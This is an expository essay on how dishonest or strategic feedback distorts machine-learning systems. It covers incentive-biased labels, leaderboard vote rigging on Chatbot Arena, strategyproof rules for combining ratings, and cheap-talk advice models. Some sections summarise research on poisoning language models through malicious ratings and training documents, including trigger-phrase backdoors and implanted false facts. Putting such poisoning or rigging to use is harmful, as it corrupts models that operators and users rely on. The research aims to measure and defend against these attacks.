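People who withhold information don't leave such a trail. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyses a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers according to the volume they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no different on paper. The researchers conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable soft information, meaning impressions and facts that don't fit on a form. The officers may have kept quiet about warning signs or stopped looking for them, but either way the bank lost the information.

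The bank's model also lost its power to predict defaults. The earlier example shows how this can happen. A loan officer approved only the 60 most reliable of 100 applicants with identical records, and a model trained on those loans predicts a 5% risk of default. If a volume bonus leads the officer to approve all 100, 13% will default. The bank has then caused concept drift by changing how it pays its staff.

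### Labels that already carry incentives

Training a system on existing records instead of new feedback does not remove the influence of people's incentives, because those incentives also affected what people recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) make this argument about health care in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They point out that health data measure patients' characteristics and outcomes imperfectly, so a model trained on the data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

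A stroke appears in the data only if the patient sought care, a doctor ordered a test, and someone entered the diagnosis. Money can affect each of these steps. People with generous insurance may see doctors more readily, and a hospital that earns a fee for every scan has a reason to order more scans. Health economists also use "moral hazard" to mean the extra care people use when somebody else pays, and the paper's title uses the term in this sense.

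Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that the predictors of recorded stroke include earlier injuries and breast findings. Colon screening and sinusitis also appear, though their links to stroke were not statistically significant. None of these is a likely cause of stroke. A more plausible explanation is that patients with these records see doctors often, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded.

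In a simplified example, a hospital sees 1,000 well-insured patients and 1,000 poorly insured patients with the same symptoms, and 50 in each group are having a stroke. The hospital earns more from scanning the well-insured, so its doctors scan 80% of them and 40% of the others. The doctors choose whom to scan at random within each group, and every scan correctly shows whether the patient is having a stroke.

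| | Well insured | Poorly insured |
|---|---|---|
| Actual strokes | 50 | 50 |
| Patients scanned | 800 | 400 |
| Strokes recorded | 40 | 20 |
| Risk that a model learns | 4% | 2% |

Every stroke the doctors recorded was real, but the model learns that well-insured patients are twice as likely to have one. Suppose the hospital then scans only patients with a predicted risk above 3%. It will scan all the well-insured patients and none of the others. Next year's records will show 50 strokes in one group and none in the other, and a model retrained on them will estimate risks of 5% and 0%. This model would also seem very accurate if the hospital tested it against its own records.

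The doctors in this example had no stake in what the model would predict, and the model may not have existed when they ordered the scans. A rule against lying to the system would therefore change nothing. The hospital would need to find out what happened to the patients it didn't scan, which is sometimes possible. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used later evidence to identify strokes that doctors had missed. In Florida, doctors were about twice as likely to miss strokes in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

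Better incentives alone would not make the labels accurate. A later study of testing for heart attacks, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022), found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A fee for each test might explain the excess, but it can't easily explain why the same doctors left high-risk patients untested. The researchers attribute this pattern to systematic errors of judgement, such as giving too much weight to obvious symptoms like chest pain. A model trained on these doctors' decisions could learn their mistakes as well as the effects of their pay.

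### Votes in public model rankings

AI developers have a strong interest in the public votes that rank their models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity and funding developers attract, and ultimately their revenue. A developer, or someone acting for one, therefore has a motive to cast dishonest votes.

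The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but researchers have shown that people can often work out which model wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model on a copy of the ranking based on about 1.7 million real votes. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Low-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move. One rose from 129th place to 125th with 381 votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations on a similar set of votes and also found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

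These counts make the attack seem easier than it would have been. The site chooses the two models at random, so someone who votes only when a particular model appears has to submit many prompts to cast one useful vote. The 696 votes in the simulation required about 45,000 prompts. If the site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, submitting them would take about 450 accounts a day, or one account well over a year.

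Chatbot Arena's operators already had protections against bots, limited how fast people could vote, checked for suspicious users, and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. Huang and colleagues told them about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on further defences. By January 2025 the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The researchers expect these measures to make an attack much more expensive, but acknowledge that someone who hired enough real people to vote could still get past them.

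There is little evidence that anyone has manipulated the ranking this way. Chatbot Arena's operators stated in the same paper that they knew of no attempts, and all the researchers worked on copies of the data. But the operators could have missed a careful attack, and they have an interest in people trusting the ranking.

Requiring logins doesn't stop a skewed choice of questions from distorting the rankings, even when every vote is honest. Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons in one language and 45% of the rest. If that language's share of prompts rises from 1% to 10%, the model's overall win rate rises from about 45% to 48.5%. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 votes from the site. By adding up to 10,000 comparisons in the language that suited a model best, they could raise some models by as many as 15 places. Dishonest votes could raise a model by up to 20 places, and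 were most effective for models just below a group of rivals with similar scores.

The main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Their results therefore apply better to the site's smaller rankings, such as the one for coding. They know of no protection on current leaderboards against a skewed choice of prompts. One remedy they suggest is sorting prompts into groups and weighting each group equally, so that extra prompts of one kind can't dominate the result.

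Developers can also choose which models they enter. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites research on private testing that let large developers test several versions of a model and report only the best result. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points (the standard deviation). The best score will be about 15 points above that version's true strength on average, so the developer gains even if every vote is honest. Fleisig and colleagues note that there is dispute over how much this has affected the real rankings.

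### Advocacy and misreporting

A person's feedback can be honest even when they want a particular answer from the system. People harmed by a system often have the strongest reason to give feedback, and its feedback channel may be the only place where they can object. Connor's false crash reports on Waze came from a real complaint that the app gave him no way to make.

One way to tell a false claim of fact from a sincere preference is to ask whether the statement would hold up if everyone knew all the facts. "There is a crash on my street" would fail this test, because anyone could see that the road was clear. "I don't want commuters on my street" would pass, because no fact about the road could show that Connor actually wanted them there. A claim that fails may be an honest mistake rather than opportunism.

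People can also misreport their preferences. A vote on Chatbot Arena is a claim about which answer the voter prefers, and only the voter knows whether it is true. An employee of one company might vote against a rival's answer that they think is better, but would not do so if the vote had no effect on the ranking. An enthusiast who really does prefer that company's answers would vote the same way in either case. Operators can rarely observe this difference directly, so they look for suspicious voting patterns.

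The loan officers had even less room than Connor to argue their case honestly. An officer may have sincerely believed that a customer with a rating of 12 would repay, but had no way to enter that opinion in the software. This might excuse some of the false entries if the officers' judgement had been good. However, loans that took several attempts to reach the cut-off defaulted more often than others with the same final rating, so on average the officers were not helping customers whom the formula had underrated.

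True but selective reports need different treatment from false ones. A resident who tells Waze about every real crash on her own street, and none elsewhere, is not lying. Waze can safely use each report to warn drivers, but more reports from her street don't mean it is more dangerous than the next one, where nobody reports crashes.

Coordinated feedback is also easy to misjudge. Suppose a company changes its chatbot in a way that makes it hard for many disabled users to use, and they agree to give every answer a thumbs-down until the company reverses the change. If a thumbs-down is supposed to mean that an answer was unhelpful, some of these ratings are false, and training on them could make good answers less likely. But if the company deletes the ratings as spam without investigating, it will miss a sincere objection from people who know something about the product that its designers apparently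 don't. It could exclude the ratings from training and still ask these users what is wrong.

Even a sincere objection doesn't settle what the operator should do. If Waze had sent the commuters down the next street instead, the people living there could have objected just as sincerely.

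## How far can one dishonest person move a system trained on many people's ratings?

An operator often can't tell which raters are lying, but it can choose how to combine their answers, which determines how much a single lie can change the result.

### The average and the median

Suppose five colleagues share a chatbot, and each states how many paragraphs a typical answer should have. They want 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. If the operator uses the average, the chatbot will write 4 paragraphs. But if the colleague who wants 8 reports 28, the total rises from 20 to 40, and the average becomes 8.

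The others can exaggerate too. If the form accepts any number from 0 to 30, the four who want shorter answers will end up reporting 0 and the fifth will report 30, which gives an average of 6. At that point nobody can get a better result by changing their own number, yet four of the five are worse off than when everyone was honest. The result also depends on the form's upper limit. If it were 50, the fifth colleague would report 40 and get 8 paragraphs.

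The median is the middle report when the operator sorts them by size. Here it is 3, whether the fifth colleague reports 8, 28 or 1,000. The colleague who wants 2 could raise it to at most 4 by reporting 4 or more, but that would move it further from what they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. The median is strategyproof as long as each person has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it.

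The drawback of this protection is that the median doesn't reflect how far away anyone's favourite is or how much they care. If the fifth colleague were new and couldn't follow short answers, while the others hardly minded the length, the chatbot would still write 3 paragraphs. The median also doesn't protect against fake accounts. If the fifth colleague opened four more accounts and reported 8 from all five, the median of the nine reports would be 8, so an operator would still have to limit what one person can do with several accounts.

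### Reward models and the Borda count

Chatbot raters usually compare answers instead of reporting numbers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, a standard reward model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives:

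$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

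Under the Borda count, a rater can help a favourite by lying about answers that have no chance of winning. Suppose five raters compare every pair among four answers. Three rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D.

| | Comparisons won by A (of 15) | Comparisons won by B (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 13 | 12 |
| One supporter of B claims to prefer C and D to A | 11 | 12 |

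The lie gives B the highest score, although three of the five raters still prefer A. The liar told the truth about A and B and lied only about two bad answers. If the operator had asked about A and B alone, the liar could not have gained anything by lying.

In a group of 500 with the same proportions, A would lead by 100 wins and each liar would cut that lead by two, so it would take 51 liars to put B ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to lie from a well-known weakness of the Borda count. They didn't measure whether real raters lie this way.

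Their example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college shows that the people with the strongest reason to lie may also have the strongest sincere need. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student, who make up 20% of users, and costs everyone else 1 point. Including it is worth

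$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

points per user on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. A student who needs the grant could respond by voting for any answer that mentions it, however bad.

A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. They suggest that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer, which would at least show the operator where raters disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness from some raters with judgments of harmlessness from others, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the estimated variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model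 learned from one kind of rating at a time. The range would reveal the disagreement over the Pell Grant, but a lying rater could widen it just as a sincere minority could.

### Exaggerating a feature nobody cares about

An operator that records who gave each rating could instead estimate each rater's preferences separately and then add them up. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can also manipulate this method.

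In their model, each of $k$ raters compares $n$ pairs of answers. Every answer $a$ has known features $\phi(a)$, such as how detailed or funny it is, and rater $i$'s satisfaction is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i(a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(a).$$

An honest rater chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula with their true weights $\theta_i$, while a dishonest rater chooses as if they had different weights. The operator wants the behaviour that gives raters the highest average satisfaction.

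The paper's simplest example has two raters and two features, which could be detail and humour. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about humour. Answer 1 has 0.5 units of each feature, and answer 2 has 0.75 units of detail and no humour.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction of the rater who likes detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True satisfaction of the rater who likes humour | 0.5 | 0 |
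| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends to dislike humour | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater gets answer 2 by pretending to dislike humour as much as they like detail. In a similar example, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible.

A rater can also exaggerate how strongly they feel by choosing the same answer every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. If the choices are perfectly consistent, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is unlimited, and only a cap set by the operator limits the estimate.

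Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to construct a much worse case. Suppose ten raters each value accuracy at 1 point, and the operator caps every weight at 11. An eleventh rater doesn't care about accuracy but likes mentions of a certain brand. One answer is accurate, which is worth 10 points in total. The other is inaccurate but mentions the brand briefly, which is worth 0.1 points to the eleventh rater. It also uses a table, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to love tables, so the estimated value of the inaccurate answer rises to 11 points and it wins. The raters' true total satisfaction falls from 10 points to 0.1.

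The paper concludes that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. This is correct as a worst case, but the example works only because the honest raters care so little. In the proof, their combined preference is about as strong as one person is allowed to claim. If each of the ten had valued accuracy at 11 points, the total of 110 would have easily beaten the false claim about tables. The method in the proof also fits separate weights for each rater, whereas an ordinary reward model pools everyone's votes, so a perfectly consistent rater adds no more votes than anyone else.

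*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in its model, RLHF would approach a strategyproof rule if liars could change which answer they chose but couldn't exaggerate how strongly they preferred it. Under a strategyproof rule, no rater can gain by lying. The rule decides one issue at a time by vote, so it doesn't cover the choice among four answers above, where one rater succeeded without exaggerating.

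### What a strategyproof rule costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof training method can come close to the best result for every possible set of preferences. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that choose one winner from three or more alternatives. Among such rules that don't involve chance and let every alternative win under some set of votes, the only strategyproof ones are dictatorships, which always pick one particular voter's favourite.

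The proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as an answer. Each rater values their favourite at 1 point, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing. Any strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater alone or ignore all but two of the answers.

Both methods can choose very bad answers. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always picks the first rater's favourite answer. That answer may be everyone else's last choice, while the first rater's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The chosen answer would then get a total of about 1 point, when the other would have got almost 10. A method that only chooses between two fixed answers could get a total close to zero, because nobody may want either of them.

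Chance doesn't solve the problem. An operator could pick one rater at random and follow that person's wishes. This is strategyproof, because a lie could only hurt the rater who happened to be picked. But suppose that ten raters have ten different favourites, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 points to each of them. Following a random rater gives a total of about 1 point, compared with 9.9 for the shared second choice. More complicated lotteries can do no better in the worst case, so with $k$ raters

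$$\frac{\text{satisfaction under a strategyproof method}}{\text{best achievable satisfaction}} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

For 1,000 raters, the bound is 0.1%. It applies to the least favourable preferences, so a strategyproof method can do much better on ordinary ones. For example, if all 1,000 raters had the same favourite, following one of them at random would lose nothing.

### A median for reward models

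The theorem assumes that raters can have any preferences at all. The five colleagues' preferences lay along a line from shorter to longer, so they could use the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same idea to each feature of an answer, and credit the underlying result to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, starts from maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs).

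The algorithm first estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across raters. If five raters weight humour at −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the rater who hates humour claims a weight of −300. Because the weights are estimates, the algorithm considers every median that the margins of error allow. It scores each possible behaviour by the least favourable of these medians and chooses the behaviour with the best score.

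With perfectly known weights, this would be exactly strategyproof. Estimation errors can give a median the wrong sign, so a lie may sometimes help a little. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by lying is about

$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa$ is larger when the rater's comparisons leave some possible behaviours poorly tested. Four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain.

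If the raters are honest, the loss compared with the best behaviour is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures only how poorly the comparisons test the best behaviour. The first term shrinks as more raters join, but the second grows. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of raters, the operator would need four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

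The guarantee holds only if satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and the chatbot can set each feature to any level regardless of the others. The best behaviour then increases every feature with a positive median weight and reduces every feature with a negative one, so each feature is decided by a separate majority vote. But real answers involve trade-offs between features, which the proof doesn't cover. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both as thorough and as short as possible.

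The proof also assumes that the median weight is close to the average once there are many raters, which matters for minorities. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not for the Pell Grant information. A fifth of users weight it at 10 and the rest at −1, so the average is 1.2 and the median is −1 however many people take part. Using the median would protect the chatbot from liars, but the chatbot would still leave out the grant.

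*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of systems that learn how to combine people's preferences, lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem. Another approach to manipulation is to pay raters in a way that makes honesty worthwhile.

### Malicious ratings from ordinary users

These proofs describe what a liar could achieve under ideal conditions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far malicious ratings can change what a language model says. Like ordinary users, their simulated attackers could write prompts and rate the model's answers, but could not write the answers themselves.

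Most of the results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. The researchers trained it on 2,000 rated examples, of which 10% were malicious and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. The malicious ratings supported false claims about imaginary things, such as a made-up animal. When asked questions with one true and one false option, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

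Random guessing would give 50%, so the model in the weaker version no longer favored the truth but did not much favor the lie either. The attack was also much less effective on open-ended questions, which offered no options. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers when asked open-ended questions about the imaginary things. With 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false claim.

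Insecure code was easier to promote. With the original 2,000 examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

The training method mattered as well. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses, the figures for false facts were only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, but judging by its figures, the attack appears to have been much weaker with direct preference optimisation.

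In a separate experiment, the researchers let the attacker write the malicious training examples directly. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers. They present this as an upper limit on what preference training can do to a model's knowledge. The experiment doesn't show what a user with only a rating button could achieve.

All the ratings in the experiments were simulated, the trained models were small, and no production system was tested. Companies may filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't examine.

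### Do large numbers dilute one liar?

A natural objection is that so many people rate a popular chatbot's answers that even a very active liar would supply far less than 10% of the feedback.

This is a good reply when many honest people rate the same thing, because one person's votes then hardly change the total, as in the earlier example of the rater who always reversed their choices. Larger public leaderboards are harder to manipulate for the same reason. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that poisoning 0.5% of the ratings could corrupt a reward model, but changing the finished chatbot took about 5%.

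A paid rater can supply a much larger share of the ratings than a user can. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, so each supplied about 2.5% of the ratings on average, and two together supplied about 5%.

Dilution also fails when hardly anyone else rates the same subject. Suppose a liar casts 100 votes for a false statement about a small company, and only 20 honest users have rated an answer about it. Even if 15 of them preferred the accurate answer, that answer would have 15 of the 120 votes. Millions of ratings of recipes and holiday plans would do little to correct this, because they contain nothing about the company.

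Hillel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a model on 10,000 ordinary ratings mixed with 100 malicious ones that supported false financial news. The model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the malicious ratings. In their experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share of the data. They think this is because the malicious ratings all move the model in one direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other things and don't counteract them.

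The strongest evidence that the number of malicious contributions can matter more than their share of the data comes from training documents, not ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They included malicious documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but about 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

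They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of malicious examples an attacker needed.

These attackers wrote the training text themselves, which someone who only rates answers can't do. The behaviour also depended on a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains, so the clean documents had almost no chance to counteract it. Further training on clean data weakened the effect, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the full training a commercial chatbot receives. The study makes it more plausible that a few hundred ratings could matter on an obscure subject, but it doesn't show that they could change a widely shared judgement.

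Some operators give users' ratings less influence than these experiments assume. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, describes models that predict users' thumbs-up ratings. The developers judged these models unsuitable for reinforcement learning, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when polite or flattering phrases are common. They now use the predictions only as an extra score when ranking possible answers. They made this change because of patterns in ordinary feedback, but it also gives a malicious user less direct influence over training.

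Having many raters doesn't remove every distortion caused by honest ones either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings and found that inconsistent raters' errors tended to go in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. An operator might therefore want to filter out inconsistent raters, but this wouldn't catch a liar who gives the same false answer every time.

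## How much can be learned from an informed person who wants a different answer?

A median protects an operator from one liar only if other people also know the answer, and often only one person does. Suppose a hospital's staffing software must decide how many extra nursing hours to give a ward next week. The right number could be anything from 0 to 100, and only the ward manager knows it. She doesn't want to waste the hospital's money, but whatever the right number is, she would like 10 hours more as a safety margin. The hospital knows she wants this margin but can't check what she tells it.

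*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from an informed person whose interests differ from the listener's. Economists call this advice cheap talk because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and nobody can verify it.

If the hospital granted every request, the manager would ask for 60 hours when the ward needed 50. If the hospital subtracted 10 hours, she would ask for 70, and if it subtracted 20, she would ask for 80. She would raise her request after every correction, so the hospital can't rely on exact numbers.

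Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a similar escalation when an algorithm advises a person. Suppose an algorithm reports each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and the loan officer doubles the odds for applicants from a group he favours. For an applicant whose true chance is 50%, the algorithm can cancel this by reporting 33%. Once the officer works this out, he reverses the correction and doubles the odds again, so the algorithm has to report 20%, then 11% after another round. Eventually it reports nearly zero for almost everyone in the group, and the officer learns almost nothing.

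### Vague answers that the hospital can believe

Let 1 stand for 100 hours. The right value $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the manager's bias is $b = 0.1$, and the hospital chooses $y$. The hospital's loss is $(y-\theta)^2$ and the manager's is $(y-\theta-b)^2$.

Suppose she says only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at $t$. The hospital's best response to "low" is the middle of that range, $t/2$, and its best response to "high" is $(1+t)/2$. If the right value is exactly $t$, the manager must be indifferent between the two answers, because otherwise she would move the line. The amount she wants, $t+b$, must therefore be halfway between the hospital's two responses:

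$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b = 0.3.$$

The hospital gives 15 hours after "low" and 65 after "high". If the ward needs 25 hours, the manager wants 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "low". If it needs 35, she wants 45 and truthfully says "high". The hospital's expected squared error is

$$0.3 \times \frac{0.3^2}{12} + 0.7 \times \frac{0.7^2}{12} \approx 0.031,$$

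compared with $1/12 \approx 0.083$ if it ignored her and always gave 50 hours. Her advice removes almost two-thirds of the error, even though she wants a different answer.

She can't credibly be more precise. She can give $n$ different answers only if $2bn(n-1) < 1$, which rules out three when $b = 0.1$. With $b = 0.05$ she could give three, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. The ranges get wider towards the top because she has a reason to exaggerate, which makes high claims harder to believe. In the two-answer case, the lower range disappears at $b = 1/4$, so with that bias or a larger one she can convey nothing.

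Crawford and Sobel proved for a much wider set of preferences that the adviser reveals only which range the value falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, confirming the theorem.

The bias gives the hospital less precise information but doesn't raise the average number of hours it gives, which is still $0.3 \times 15 + 0.7 \times 65 = 50$. On average, then, the manager doesn't get her safety margin. She would be better off if she could commit to telling the exact truth, because her average loss would fall from about 0.041 to 0.01.

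An error of 0.031 is also the best result the hospital can get from her advice. If the hospital expects her answers to be meaningless, it will ignore them, and then she has no reason to make them meaningful.

### Reporting a dataset instead of a number

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to people who supply training data. A user has a private dataset and sends the learner a dataset that may be true or false. The learner knows the user's bias and allows for it when choosing a model. The paper presents this as a way for users to protect themselves from a company's biased system. But the results depend only on the gap between what the two sides want, so they also apply to an honest operator with a biased supplier.

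Their example is a loan-scoring formula that gives one weight to income and another to credit history, both measured from 0 to 1. The user's data contain three applicants:

| Income | Credit history | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The formula that best fits these data gives each feature a weight of 1/3. The user wants more generous scores and would prefer each weight to be 0.1 higher, about 0.43. The third applicant would then score 0.87 instead of 0.67.

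The data matter to the learner only as evidence of which weights are right, so two datasets that imply the same weights are interchangeable. A report is then effectively a claim about the range in which the right weights lie. If there is one weight, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the ward manager's results apply exactly, and the data can influence the learner only if the bias is below 1/4.

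Having several weights helps because the user and the learner may agree about some aspects of the model. In the loan example, the user wants both weights to rise by the same amount and so has no reason to lie about the difference between them. Aryal and colleagues prove that the user can reveal this difference exactly and be vague only about the overall level, provided that the learner could infer nothing about one from the other. They also prove that if the learner is equally uncertain in every direction, as with a symmetrical bell curve, the user can convey some information however large the bias is.

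Similarly, if the ward manager wants more hours but doesn't mind when they fall, she could truthfully say how to divide the hours between day and night. This would stop working if wards with more night work usually needed more hours in total. The hospital would then take a large night share as a sign of greater need, and she would have a reason to exaggerate that share.

Aryal and colleagues tested their methods on four real datasets, including credit approvals and school admissions, with two kinds of model. They set the biases themselves, and no people took part. In all eight combinations of dataset and model, the user did better on average than if the learner had ignored the report, although the gains varied widely between runs. When they added noise to what the learner received, the method never helped the user on census data with the simpler model. Finding the user's best report can also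 be impractical when there are many weights, because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

The learner in this theory is also unlike most real ones. It treats a dataset as a coded message from someone with a known motive and may choose a model that doesn't fit the reported data. The theory therefore shows what an operator could learn by allowing for the supplier's bias, which ordinary training doesn't do because it takes the data at face value.

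### Letting the adviser decide

The hospital could instead let the ward manager set the hours herself. She would use everything she knows but always choose 10 hours too many, so the squared error would be $b^2 = 0.01$, a third of the error when she only advises the hospital.

| Bias $b$ | Hospital ignores her | Hospital listens | She decides | She decides, up to a cap of $1-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
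| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

In this example, letting her decide is better than listening to her advice whenever that advice is informative at all. It is also better than ignoring her as long as $b^2$ is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person handing over the decision worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

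But a fixed cap can help. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 90 hours. The manager wants 90 or more only when the ward needs at least 80, and in those cases the ward needs 90 on average. With the best cap, letting her decide is better than ignoring her until the bias reaches 0.5. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) find that such limits are the best arrangement for small biases under almost all common distributions. They note that many firms let managers approve investments only up to a certain size.

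All this depends on the hospital keeping its promise. When the manager chooses 60 hours, the hospital can infer that the ward needs 50 and will be tempted to give it that instead. If she expects this, she is only giving advice again. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, the person in charge makes the same kind of decision many times and later learns the right answer, so breaking the promise can harm later decisions. The hospital would gain 0.01 by overruling the manager once, but if she then gave only vague advice, it would lose about 0.021 on every later decision. It should therefore keep the promise unless it cares little about the future.

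The advantage of letting the adviser decide can disappear when the decision is yes or no. Suppose a loan's value to the bank is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The bank wants to approve loans worth more than 0, and the loan officer wants to approve those worth more than −0.2. If the officer recommends approval whenever he wants it, the loans he recommends are worth 0.4 on average and the ones he advises rejecting are worth −0.6, so the bank should follow his advice in both cases. The outcome is the same as if he made the decision himself. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that this holds generally for such decisions if the bias is small and the person in charge has no information of their own.

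These calculations also assume that the adviser knows the right answer. Real experts make mistakes and have biases, so field studies are needed to show whether letting them decide improves decisions.

### Designing an algorithm for a biased decision maker

When a person makes the final decision, the operator can still choose what information the software gives that person. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses an operator who designs a prediction algorithm and then, in each case, either acts on its prediction or leaves the decision to someone with private information. One of Xu's examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the highest risk scores automatically lead to an investigation and social workers decide the other cases. Suppose investigations are burdensome, so a worker starts one only if the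 chance of serious harm is at least 50%, but the agency wants one whenever the chance is at least 30%.

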